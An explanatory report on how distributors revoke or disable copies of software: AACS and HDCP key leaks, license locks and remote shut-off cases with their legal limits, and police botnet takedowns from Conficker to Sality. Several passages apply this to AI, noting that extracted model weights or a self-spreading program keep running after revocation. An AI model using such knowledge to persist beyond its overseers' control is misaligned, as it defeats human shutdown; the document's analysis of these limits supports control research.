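In February 2007 someone using the name Arnezami published a processing key, the AACS term for a key that decrypts the disc key. It worked on every disc then on sale. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), one of a series of blog posts by the computer scientists Edward Felten and J. Alex Halderman, all existing discs listed the same 512 processing keys, and each player could compute only one of them. AACS LA could have used different sets on different discs, so that one leaked key would open fewer films. Felten and Halderman did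 not know why it had not done this.

AACS LA sent demand letters to websites that published the key, but the blog Freedom to Tinker reported that the key had already spread across the web. Revocation took longer because the leaked keys came from programs that play discs on a computer, and revoking them at once would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing new discs. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains that AACS LA therefore had the makers issue new versions with new keys first. AACS LA's license agreement also gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before a revocation.

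The first discs that excluded the leaked keys were due in shops on May 22, about three months after the first player key leaked. Customers who got them early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. But on May 17 SlySoft, a company in Antigua, released a version of its copying software that could copy the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until the revocation went through. AACS LA could revoke that key too, but only after another 90-day notice period. Even without the notice period, making and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks.

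The Los Angeles Times' *More DRM woes for Hollywood* (2007) counted this as the fourth program or device whose keys had leaked. SlySoft later announced that it had bypassed the next renewal too, according to CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection*.

The cryptography worked, but the studios couldn't revoke keys fast enough to keep up with the attackers. Although the leak was detected quickly, publishing the revocation took months because it required new discs, and the attackers had a spare key ready.

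Renewal still made copying harder. Hobbyists had worked out the early attacks together on a public forum, but the key that unlocked the May discs came from SlySoft, a company that kept its method secret. SlySoft also had to find new keys and update its product after each renewal. The older protection on DVDs could not be renewed this way, so once it was broken, copying software could keep using the same method.

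### Finding the player that leaked

The licensing body can only revoke a player it has identified, but an attacker might keep a player's keys secret and run a website that unlocks discs for other people. In Princeton CITP's *AACS*, Halderman describes how the licensing body could trace the player by sending the website a fake header that only half of all players can open. The result shows which half the player is in, and the next fake header splits that half in two. In the simplest case, about 31 rounds would pick out one player among two billion.

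A careful attacker would not answer every request, and Halderman acknowledged that an attacker can defeat this search by restricting who may use the website. He wrote that the mathematical proof for a related tracing method rests on "some pretty strong assumptions".

Tracing leaked keys to one player and revoking it may not stop the leaks. AACS allows each machine to have its own keys, so one machine can be revoked without affecting others. But if a design flaw exposed the keys, someone could buy another machine of the same model and extract its keys too. The licensing body would then have to keep revoking single machines or revoke the whole model, which would also affect every honest customer who owns one.

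### Old discs and decrypted copies

AACS can exclude a player only from discs made after the revocation. The headers on older discs don't change, so a leaked key still opens every disc it opened before. Honest owners of the player can keep watching their existing discs, but the studios cannot protect the films on those discs again by revoking the key.

Revocation has even less effect on a film that someone has already decrypted. The decrypted copy doesn't need a disc key, so any ordinary video program can play it. One working player is enough to make that copy, and everyone else can duplicate it. Revoking the player afterward might protect films released later, but it wouldn't stop people from playing or copying this one.

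The same would be true of an AI model distributed in encrypted form. If a customer extracted the decrypted weights, revoking their keys could stop the customer from decrypting the next version, but the extracted file would still run on any suitable computer.

### When anyone can make a valid key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television. Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006) explains that before sending its highest-quality video, the player checks that the television is an authorized device and agrees on a secret key with it. Each device has a public number and matching secret keys, which a licensing authority produces from a master secret. The player also checks the television's number against a list of revoked numbers.

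In *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001), Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed that the secret keys of about 40 devices were enough to reveal the master secret in seconds. Anyone who had it could impersonate any device or create new keys that appeared on no revocation list. The flaw arose because the designers wanted to keep the chips cheap. They wanted the whole system to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they invented their own cryptography instead of using a standard method. Crosby and colleagues recommended abandoning it.

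In 2010 the HDCP master key appeared on a public website, and Intel, whose subsidiary licensed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. The authority could still add numbers to its revocation list, but anyone with the master key could generate another number, which leaked AACS player keys had never let anyone do.

Browser makers could stop trusting Entrust because there were other certificate issuers. HDCP had only one authority, so rejecting all its keys would have cut off every licensed television. A later version of HDCP used public-key certificates, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), but equipment people already owned still had the old keys.

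The leak probably did less damage than it could have. In Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, Intel said it did not believe software alone could exploit the key, and it threatened legal action against makers of unauthorized devices. Felten expected most established manufacturers to keep buying licenses. Even after keys leak, a company with a brand and shops to supply has reasons to obey a license that an anonymous copier does not.

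### What a few weeks of delay are worth

Studios do not need protection to last forever. Most of a film's sales come soon after release, so a system that holds out for some weeks may pay for itself. Felten put this into a simple model for Princeton CITP in January 2007. He assumed that the value of protecting a disc declines exponentially over a typical period L, and that attackers break a new player every C days on average. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep roughly this share of the value:

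share kept = C / (C + L)

The formula is easiest to derive for a single disc and an attacker who uses each key immediately. After t days, the disc's remaining value is proportional to e^(−t/L), and the chance that nobody has broken a player is e^(−t/C). Multiplying these two terms and adding up the products over all days gives C/(C + L) of the original value.

Felten guessed that C would be a few weeks and L a few months. If C is three weeks and L is 13 weeks, the studios would keep about 19% of the value. One reader thought L was much shorter, because no title in the Billboard top ten of DVDs had been on the chart for more than five weeks. If C and L are both three weeks, the studios would keep 50%.

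Both figures probably make AACS look more effective than it was. In the model, the licensing body can revoke a compromised player as soon as an attacker uses it, but in 2007 revocation took three months, and every film released in the meantime was also exposed.

The best measurements of how much revenue is saved by delaying a crack come from computer games. William Volckmann studied 86 PC games released between 2014 and 2022 with Denuvo, a copy protection system. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that games cracked in their first week lost about 20% of their revenue, while those cracked after six weeks lost about 5%. According to heise online's *Games*, a crack after twelve weeks made practically no difference because the games were earning so little by then.

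Volckmann had no sales figures, so he estimated them from user reviews and player counts. He found that attackers did not crack expensive or well-reviewed games any sooner. This eases a more serious worry, that attackers might choose certain kinds of games to crack first, which would distort the comparison.

Similar evidence exists for films at the cinema. *The Expendables 3* leaked before its release in 2014, and Technology Policy Institute's *The Expendables 3 Leak and the Financial Impact of Pre-Release Piracy* describes a statistical study of such leaks by the same authors. The study found that films leaked before release earned 19% less at the box office than they would have if pirated copies had appeared only after release. The leaked copies cannot have come from discs on sale in shops, so the study supports the value of delaying piracy, but not the value of AACS in particular.

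Delay is worth this much because people lose interest in a film or a game. It may be worth as much to an AI company protecting its sales, since a newer model will soon replace the current one. A few weeks' delay is less useful to a regulator who revokes a model's license because it helps people make weapons, since the copy that leaks afterwards will be just as dangerous.

### Streaming

Streaming services can revoke access to old films as well as new ones, because the player must request a key over the internet. *Your DRM Can Watch You Too* describes Google's Widevine as the most widely deployed system of this kind in 2023. When a customer presses play, the Widevine component in the browser or device requests a license from a server. If the server denies the request, the film stays encrypted, even if the same device played it yesterday. Some licenses also require the device to fetch new keys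 from time to time, though a service can allow stored licenses for offline viewing.

How well a device guards its keys depends on its hardware. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content Delivery* (2023) describes three security levels. The stronger two rely on a key that the factory installs in each device, an approach that also appears in proposals for licensing AI chips. The weakest uses only software and is meant for devices whose processors have no protected area. If someone extracts a decrypted film from any of these devices, the service can refuse to give that device another license, but the extracted copy will play without one.

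## Commercial software: license servers, remote shut-off and the courts

A company that licenses software usually knows its customers and has a contract with each. If it wants a customer to stop using a program, it can build a lock into the program or sue. The lock is quicker and cheaper, but several vendors who used one ended up in court, and British courts convicted two of them.

### How a program checks its license

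The simplest lock is a product key, a string of letters and numbers that the customer types in during installation. The installer runs a calculation to check whether the vendor could have issued that key. It does this without contacting the vendor, so the vendor doesn't learn how many people have used the same key and can't withdraw it from a program that has already accepted it. The vendor can still refuse to supply updates. A 2002 Associated Press report, in Government Technology's *Group OKs Changes for Internet Commerce*, describes Microsoft's plan to block some illegal copies of Windows XP from downloading future security fixes.

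Activation ties the key to one machine. The program sends the vendor the key and details of the computer's hardware, and the vendor returns a digitally signed file that identifies that hardware. Each time the program starts, it compares the file with the computer it is running on. If someone copies the whole installation to a second computer, the comparison fails. But if the program contacts the vendor only once, a later revocation never reaches it.

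Businesses with many occasional users often buy floating licenses. An engineering firm might install a design program on 200 computers but pay for only 40 people to use it at once. A license server on the firm's network issues a license to each copy that starts and takes it back when the user quits, so a 41st person must wait. The vendor signs the file that sets the number of licenses and their end date. Because the server belongs to the customer, the vendor usually revokes the licenses by declining to sign a new file when the old one expires.

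A dongle is a small device that plugs into the computer and contains a secret key. The program sends it a number, and only a device with the right key can compute the correct reply. A copy of the program is useless without the dongle. Dongles work without a network, so the vendor can't cancel one remotely. Unless the dongle has a built-in time limit, the vendor has to get it back.

Haas Automation, which makes computer-controlled machine tools, built a limit of this kind into the machines themselves. According to *Access?* (2009), a legal blog's account of a lawsuit against the company, each machine shuts down after 800 hours of use unless the owner enters a code from the dealer. At 40 hours a week, the owner needs a new code every 20 weeks.

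Subscription software commonly uses a lease. Adobe's programs, such as Photoshop, work offline but try to validate the subscription every 30 days. If they can't connect, customers on annual plans have another 99 days to reconnect, according to Adobe's *Internet connectivity, offline grace period, and reminders*. After that, the program opens one last time. A customer who went offline just after a successful check could therefore use a revoked subscription for about 129 days.

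VMware's software, which runs many virtual computers on one physical server, now has a 180-day lease. Before the lease ends, the customer has to report its usage and download an updated license. The same rule applies to sites with no internet connection, according to *License Expiry Date Discrepancy in VCF 9.0.x after License addition* from Broadcom, which bought VMware in 2023. Broadcom can refuse to renew the license.

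When a license for a VMware version before 9 expires, virtual computers that are already on keep running, but the customer can't create new ones or change existing settings, according to Broadcom's *VCF (Prior to 9.0) License Key Per Component Expiration Behavior*. This compromise between failing open and failing closed protects a business from a sudden shutdown over a missed renewal, but an AI agent on one of those virtual computers would also keep running.

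When software is delivered only as an online service, the customer has an account but no copy of the program. The vendor can close the account at any time.

The table assumes that the vendor has revoked the license and that nobody has altered the program.

| Method | The customer's own installation | A copy on another computer |
|---|---|---|
| Product key | Keeps running | Installs and runs with the same key |
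| One-time activation | Keeps running | Doesn't start, because the vendor refuses to activate it |
| Floating license | Runs until the server's license file expires | Doesn't start unless it can reach the server |
| Dongle without a time limit | Keeps running | Runs only if someone moves the dongle |
| Lease with a grace period | Runs until the grace period ends | Doesn't start without a new validation |
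| Online service | None exists | None exists |

Some customers get a lock removed. In a 1992 British case, a supplier locked a printing company out of its software, and the company paid a specialist £1,000 to override the password protection. *Time to Drop the Bomb?* (SCL, 2003), an article by the solicitor Tim Sewart, gives this figure. Once someone has removed a check, other people can copy the altered program as easily as they copy a decrypted film.

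Leases also cause trouble when the vendor goes out of business, because nobody is left to renew them. Some customers have the vendor deposit its source code with an independent escrow agent, who releases it if the vendor fails. Sewart advises checking that the deposited code contains no time limit, or that the necessary passwords are deposited with it.

### Revlon's warehouses, 1990

Revlon, the cosmetics company, hired a small Californian firm called Logisticon to write inventory software for its warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey. Revlon said the software never worked properly. On October 9, 1990, it told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments until Logisticon fixed the faults. Early on October 16, Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by telephone and disabled the software.

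The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) reports that both warehouses shut down for three days and that Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. Logisticon's president wrote to Revlon that he had been "forced into using the only leverage available", and offered to restore the software within hours of their agreeing on payment. Logisticon restored it on October 19, under some pressure.

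The unpaid bill was $180,000, and Revlon said the shutdown had kept it from shipping as much as $60 million in goods, according to Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick*. Revlon was suing for damages, so it had a reason to give a high figure, and goods shipped three days late aren't lost. It also had two other distribution centers, and its spokesman said there would be no shortage in shops. Even so, the shutdown put far more at stake than the debt.

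Revlon sued and called the shutdown extortion. Logisticon called it a repossession and argued that Revlon, a giant corporation, was using software it refused to pay for. The companies settled, so no court ruled on whether a vendor may shut off a customer's software in this way.

### Orwell on the Kindle, 2009

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* that customers had already bought for its Kindle e-readers, because the editions were unauthorized. The deletion affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles. Justin Gawronski, a high school student, lost the copy of *1984* he had been making notes on for a summer assignment, and his notes no longer referred to any text.

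Amazon could delete the books because Kindles ran Amazon's software and stayed in contact with its servers. The device followed instructions to remove a book just as it followed instructions to download one. Few owners would have tried to prevent this, since they had bought the books in good faith and didn't know that Amazon would delete them. An owner who had moved a book to an ordinary computer and removed its copy protection would have kept it.

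It was less clear that Amazon had the right to delete the e-books. Its terms made customers licensees rather than owners, but InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* notes that lawyers disputed whether the terms allowed Amazon to delete a purchase. EFF, a digital rights group, thought the deletion appeared to violate the terms.

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, apologized and called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". Gawronski and another customer sued within days of the apology. Amazon later offered affected customers $30, but Gawronski didn't drop the case. *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) reports that Amazon settled it by paying $150,000 to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The lead firm promised to give its share to charity.

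Amazon also had to promise not to delete books remotely from devices bought and used in the United States unless the customer consents or asks for a refund, according to SlashGear's *Amazon 1984 ebook case settled*. FindLaw lists two more exceptions, for court orders and for stopping a computer virus. Amazon therefore kept the technical ability to delete books, and a court could still order it to do so.

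### Adobe's Venezuelan customers, 2019

Sanctions can make a vendor withdraw licenses from customers it has no dispute with. In August 2019 the US government issued an executive order against the government of Venezuela. Two months later Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in the country on October 28, paid or free. It also said the order prevented it from giving refunds. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out that the order blocked the Venezuelan government's property and didn't cover business with private citizens.

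Thacker (2019), in *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions*, reported on October 10 that Adobe would refund customers after all. Later that month the US government gave Adobe a license to serve Venezuela, and Adobe told subscribers that they could keep their accounts and would get 90 days free. It said that anyone who had already lost access would have it back within a week. Enterprise licenses had continued throughout.

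Adobe may have read the order broadly to be safe. Serving a customer the order prohibits risks a government penalty, while cutting off customers unnecessarily risks mainly complaints and lost sales. Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 also went further than the government required, though for technical reasons.

If Adobe had carried out its plan, some programs already on customers' computers would have kept working after October 28. Under Adobe's present grace periods, an annual subscriber who passed a license check just before that date and then stayed offline could have used the software until early March.

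### When a vendor may use the lock

Lawyers call remote shut-off by a vendor "electronic self-help" because the vendor enforces its rights without going to court. Disabling software on a customer's machine can be a computer crime, even when the customer owes money. A supplier named Goulden locked a printing company's software over £2,275 in unpaid fees. The company put its losses at £36,000, and a court convicted Goulden under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. In 1993 a court also convicted another developer, Whitaker, who had argued that he could disable a customer's software because he owned the rights in it.

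According to SCL, the customer's clear consent to the shut-off, preferably in the original contract, would have protected both men. Without consent, a supplier also risks a civil claim. In *Rubicon Computer Systems v United Paints*, the supplier planted a lock in a customer's system during a payment dispute and later triggered it. The court held that the supplier had broken the contract and that the customer could recover the purchase price. Even a supplier with consent can commit blackmail by threatening a shut-off, if a court decides that the threat was not a proper way to press its claim.

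In American law, too, the legality of disabling software depends largely on permission. In *The Danger With Time Bombs*, Grosdidier (2011) describes a supplier of medical imaging software that sent a customer an update disk with a hidden time limit, to force it into a new license agreement. The customer sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court let the claim proceed and barred the supplier from withholding the disks that would reset the time limit.

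A lock built in from the start is legally safer for the vendor. Swearingen, who sued Haas Automation over its 800-hour limit, had fallen behind on his payments, and his machine had twice stopped over a weekend. The judge dismissed his claim under California's computer crime statute because Haas had programmed the lock at the factory and so didn't need to "access" the machine to shut it down. Swearingen also knew that he would need a code every 800 hours, and he didn't show that Haas had ever refused him one. The judge added that withholding a code to force payment would arguably be a disruption "without permission". On that reasoning, a vendor may build in a time limit but could still be liable for refusing to extend it until the customer pays.

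The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for US states, was meant to set clearer rules, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia passed "bomb shelter" laws to stop it from being enforced in their states, according to Wiggin and Dana's *E-commerce* (2003).

Virginia's version is still in force. Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* forbids self-help in mass-market deals. In other deals, the customer must agree separately to the term that allows it, and the vendor must give 45 days' notice, stating the breach, to a person the customer has named. The vendor may not shut off the software if it has reason to know that this will substantially harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that affects outsiders. A vendor that breaks these rules owes damages. If it gave no notice,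 these can include the customer's lost business, even where the contract rules that out. Logisticon gave Revlon no warning, so it would have broken the notice rule.

In 2002 the drafters of UCITA went further and removed self-help from the model law. Their announcement, *Amendments to UCITA approved*, says that vendors may not electronically disable software over a breach of contract, but can get a faster hearing in court. Opponents thought the ban too narrow. Miriam Nisbet, who led a group campaigning against UCITA, told the Associated Press that it covered only the termination of a license agreement. The ban also had no effect until a state adopted it, and Virginia kept its old rule.

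The American Law Institute, a law-reform organization, later proposed similar limits for courts to adopt. *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, an article by the drafters, explains that a vendor could not disable software remotely in consumer deals or under standard-form contracts for generally available software. In other deals, the vendor would need a conspicuous contract term, notice, a chance for the customer to fix the problem, and a court order. Vendors that sell to large companies objected that these customers can protect themselves. The drafters answered that many business customers are small firms that can't afford a lawyer, and that a back door for the vendor is a security risk.

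These limits don't apply when the software runs on the vendor's own system, because refusing access does not count as disabling it. Under the proposal, a vendor would need a court's permission to stop a copy in a customer's warehouse, but not to close an online account that the same warehouse depended on, even though the harm to the customer could be just as bad. The provider of a hosted AI model could therefore cut off a customer without going to court.

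European courts and legislators have set different limits on remote shut-off. In October 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a bank's rental contract for electric car batteries, which let the bank remotely stop a battery from charging if it ended the rental because of a breach. Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice* reports that the court struck down this term in consumer contracts. The customer owned the car, which was worth much more than the battery and generally couldn't use another make of battery. The term also made the customer responsible for securing continued use, though the law normally makes the owner of rented property bear the risk that the renter keeps using it. The bank could still claim compensation or ask for a deposit.

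The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, which covers contracts with consumers, gives sellers of digital content more freedom. Article 16(5) allows the trader to prevent any further use after a contract is terminated, for example by disabling the consumer's account. The trader must still let consumers retrieve content they created, free of charge and within a reasonable time. A student in Gawronski's position might use this rule to recover his notes, but the rule exempts content that has no use outside the product, which may include notes on a deleted book.

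### Unlawful but still running

Article 17 of the European Union directive separately requires the consumer to stop using the product and not to pass it on. A consumer who ignores this breaks the law, but the program keeps working unless the trader has blocked it.

Ending a copyright license has the same limited effect. Installing and running a program involves copying it, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Once that permission ends, further copying is generally an infringement, and the owner can ask a court for damages or an order to stop. But the owner first has to find out that the customer is still using the program, then decide whether a lawsuit is worth the money. Sewart points out that some good claims are too small to be worth suing over, which is why suppliers are tempted by locks.

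Many of VMware's older customers had bought perpetual licenses, which let them use a particular version indefinitely, with updates available under a separate support contract. After buying VMware, Broadcom stopped selling perpetual licenses and pushed customers toward subscriptions, which Techzine reports sometimes raised costs by 300% or more. In 2025, Broadcom sent letters to customers whose support had ended. They could keep the software, but Broadcom said that using updates released after their support expired infringed its rights, and told them to remove those updates.

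The letters could not remove the updates. Broadcom relied on a contract term requiring customers to report how they used VMware, but customers prepare these reports themselves. According to Heise's *Expired support*, Dean Colpitts, chief technology officer of a Canadian IT company, said that Broadcom therefore had no way to detect a false one. It's FOSS's *Broadcom is Bullying Enterprises with VMware Audits* reports that some customers then received notices of a formal audit. In version 9, Broadcom no longer has to rely on letters alone. Broadcom's *License within VVF or VCF environment show as expiring earlier than expected* warns that customers who let the 180-day lease lapse can't start any new operations.

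## Botnet takedowns: stopping software that spreads without permission

To stop a botnet, police have to disable or delete the malicious software, or malware, directly on computers that belong to strangers. They have no license to revoke and, unlike Broadcom, no list of customers to write to.

### How infected computers get their orders

Home and office networks usually block connections from outside, so most malware starts the connection to its operator. Investigators who answer in the operator's place learn which computers are infected and can sometimes order the malware to stop.

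In the simplest botnets, the malware contains the address of a fixed command server. Police can seize the server, or get the domain registry to redirect its domain name to a computer of their own, known as a sinkhole. The sinkhole logs connections from infected machines and keeps them from reaching the operator.

Some malware calculates a new list of domain names every day so that it doesn't depend on one address. The operator runs the same calculation and needs to register only one of the names to reach the infected computers. Investigators who take the program apart can also work out the names in advance, but they have to register or block all of them.

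Computers in a peer-to-peer botnet pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to seize. Each infected computer keeps a list of others. Investigators can join the network and replace the entries in these lists with the addresses of sinkhole servers they control. GameOver Zeus, which investigators disrupted in 2014, used both peer lists and generated domain names. According to CrowdStrike, a security company, investigators had to block the domain names and spread a false peer list at the same time, while also disrupting the operator's servers.

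Some botnet operators now use channels that no court can shut down. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, the operators of Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, published their servers' addresses in transactions on the Solana blockchain. Nobody can take entries in this public ledger offline by ordinary means. Glassworm also had three other channels.

The operators of most botnets can shut down their malware remotely by sending it a command. Investigators can use the same command if the malware accepts it from anyone who controls the channel that carries it, but newer malware often accepts only commands signed with the operator's private key.

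| Measure | What investigators need | Effect on an installed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the command server | The server's location and legal power over it | Keeps running |
| Register the generated names first | The formula for the names and the help of every registry | Keeps running, but calls a sinkhole |
| Put false entries in the peer lists | A way to join the network | Keeps running without its operator |
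| Send a stop command | Control of the channel, and a command the malware accepts | Stops, perhaps only until the next restart |
| Send an uninstall command | Control of the channel, and a command the malware accepts | No longer starts, though some files may remain |

### Conficker: nearly a million machines after six years

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself), appeared in November 2008. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but in January 2009 a third of all machines still lacked the fix. An updated version also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which made it harder to remove.

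Each computer infected with Conficker tried 250 new domain names a day. In late January 2009, Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block them all. Two small mistakes in March let the operators reach some of the machines and install a new version, which generated 50,000 names a day and could pass updates directly between machines. In April the operators used it to sell almost a million people a fake antivirus program for $50 to $100 a copy.

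The group otherwise kept the operators out, and the operators eventually abandoned the botnet. But the worm could spread without their commands, and infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group started blocking domains.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast people cleaned their machines. The logs record internet addresses rather than individual computers. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. The researchers therefore counted the addresses seen each hour. This misses computers that are switched off, but it makes trends comparable across countries.

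They divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers and fitted a curve to each of 62 countries. After the peak, the curve has this form:

infected machines at time t = H × e^(−γ(t − p))

H is the number of infections at the peak, p is the week of the peak, and γ is the rate of decline per week. The median γ was 0.009, a decline of 37% a year. At that rate, half the infections are gone after a year and a half, but getting rid of 99% takes almost ten years. Infections fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group cut off the operators.

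Australia, Germany, Japan and a few other countries had set up national centers that told internet providers which customers had infected computers and helped those customers remove the malware, but Conficker did not disappear from machines there any faster than elsewhere. With so few centers, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, and staff at the German center said that much of the country's work on Conficker had come before it opened in 2010. Some providers may also have ignored the infections because the botnet no longer had an operator.

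A GameOver Zeus infection could be a sign that a machine had other malware too. About 15% of the IP addresses that contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole in late 2014 also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole's logs. Shared and changing addresses can distort this figure, but matching the logs day by day still gave an overlap of 6%.

In many countries, people cleaned up Conficker more slowly than they replaced Windows XP and Vista, two of the systems it could infect. The remaining infections were therefore mostly on computers whose owners upgraded later than average. Two North American internet providers told researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings, and that others cleaned their computers but soon had them infected again.

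Unlicensed software was more closely linked to how far Conficker spread than to how fast it disappeared. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with little, after allowing for their general level of technology and use of vulnerable Windows versions. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy, although Microsoft has repeatedly said it sends them security updates too. A comparison between countries can't prove that this fear caused the difference, but if it did, the threat of disabling unlicensed copies left many computers open to Conficker. Asghari and colleagues recommended delivering security updates to every machine, licensed or not.

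### Coreflood: a stop command at every restart

Coreflood recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords, and had infected more than two million computers in almost a decade. In April 2011 the US government seized five of its command servers and 29 domain names. Coreflood would keep running and collecting information if it got no answer from a server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. So the government obtained a temporary restraining order that let it replace the seized servers with substitutes. These sent Coreflood's own stop command to infected computers in the United States that contacted them.

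This worked because Coreflood was an old program. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that many newer botnets would have checked whether the command came from their operators.

The command lasted only until the computer restarted. Coreflood then started again, called the substitute server and received the command again, so the server had to stay online as long as any infected computers remained. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) asked the court to extend the order for this reason. It also reported that daily calls from infected computers in the United States had fallen by nearly 90% between April 13 and April 22.

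Calls also fell by more than 75% abroad, where no computer received the stop command. Most of the American decline therefore probably had other causes. The government named two: Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus programs had caught up with it, and the FBI and internet providers were warning victims. The FBI had probably reached fewer victims abroad, which suggests that the halt to updates mattered a great deal. The figures are rough because a computer that restarts three times a day makes three calls.

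The stop command still helped victims. A hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. With the malware stopped, its staff could investigate and repair the damage without also having to keep those computers from leaking data.

The government was more cautious about removing Coreflood, and removed it only from the computers of victims who agreed in writing. By June, according to Krebs on Security (2011), the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm. The botnet had included hundreds of thousands of computers. Barry Greene, whose nonprofit ran the substitute servers, told Krebs on Security that officials "didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit".

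### Emotet: an uninstaller, then a comeback

Ten years later, police removed the Emotet malware from computers without asking each owner. Emotet spread mainly through email attachments and then installed other malware, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021.

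In January 2021 police from several countries took control of Emotet's servers. Foreign officers working with the FBI replaced the malware on servers in their jurisdiction with a file they had written, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine Emotet update. The file stopped Emotet's operators from communicating with those computers and was set to uninstall Emotet on April 25, 2021. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analyzed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, thought the police might have delayed the removal to give administrators time to check their systems for other infections.

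The uninstaller disabled Emotet without fully deleting it. It removed the settings that made Emotet start with Windows, but it tried and failed to move the program file, according to the Malwarebytes analysis quoted in TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. It also left behind any other malware that Emotet had installed.

Estimates of how many computers this affected vary widely. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) puts the number at roughly a million, while the German federal police reported more than 50,000 systems redirected to their servers. The higher number may come from addresses collected over many months, so it would include computers that owners had already cleaned and count others more than once.

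Emotet returned on November 15, 2021. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) describes new emails that carried it in Word and Excel attachments. *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (HKCERT, 2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, had started installing Emotet on computers it controlled. In earlier years, Emotet had installed TrickBot. Police had arrested two people, but somebody still had the program and a way to distribute it, so uninstalling the old copies did not prevent new ones.

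### Qakbot and PlugX

In August 2023 the FBI and its foreign partners took down Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers and used them to make infected computers download an uninstaller. It also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests. By December, Microsoft had found a small new email campaign spreading Qakbot.

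PlugX is much older, and US prosecutors say that hackers working for the Chinese government used it to steal information. One version copies itself to USB drives, so it spread to many computers that its operators probably never meant to infect. The operators abandoned the internet address that this version contacted. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7 and began receiving connections from up to 100,000 addresses a day.

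Sekoia found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French police used it first, and the FBI then sent it to infected computers in the United States after checking that the command didn't affect their normal functions or collect anything from them. By January 2025 the FBI had deleted PlugX from 4,258 of these computers. The command couldn't reach offline computers or unplugged USB drives, and either could start a new infection later.

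### Sality, August 2026

The takedown most relevant to self-copying software was that of Sality, on August 31, 2026. Active since 2003, Sality attached itself to program files and spread when people shared those files or opened them from USB drives and network folders. Its operator didn't have to do anything to keep it spreading. CyberScoop reports that it infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years, and that just over 15,000 of them were still connected at the end.

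Sality was also a peer-to-peer botnet. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), each infected computer kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach from the internet. Every 40 minutes it checked whether they were still online. It raised the reputation of those that answered and removed those that repeatedly failed to. Sality accepted any reachable machine that gave the right replies, without checking who ran it.

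CrowdStrike, working with police in several countries, used this routine to remove the real super peers from the lists and insert its own sinkholes. It started with the super peers themselves. Most of the other infected computers were behind firewalls, where CrowdStrike couldn't contact them, so it had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole. Police also seized domains in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and CrowdStrike coordinated the removal of web addresses from which Sality downloaded other malware.

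Sality's operator couldn't easily have fixed the flaws in its communication system in advance. Sality spread by infecting files, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet in two. The flaws therefore remained for 20 years.

But Sality did check digital signatures on the programs it downloaded, which is probably why CrowdStrike isolated the infected computers rather than sending them an uninstaller. Malware already on those computers remains active. For the past eight years, Sality had mainly distributed a program that detects when a user copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the thief's, and an installed copy could keep diverting payments. Infected files can also still spread without the operator. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find the infected computers' owners.

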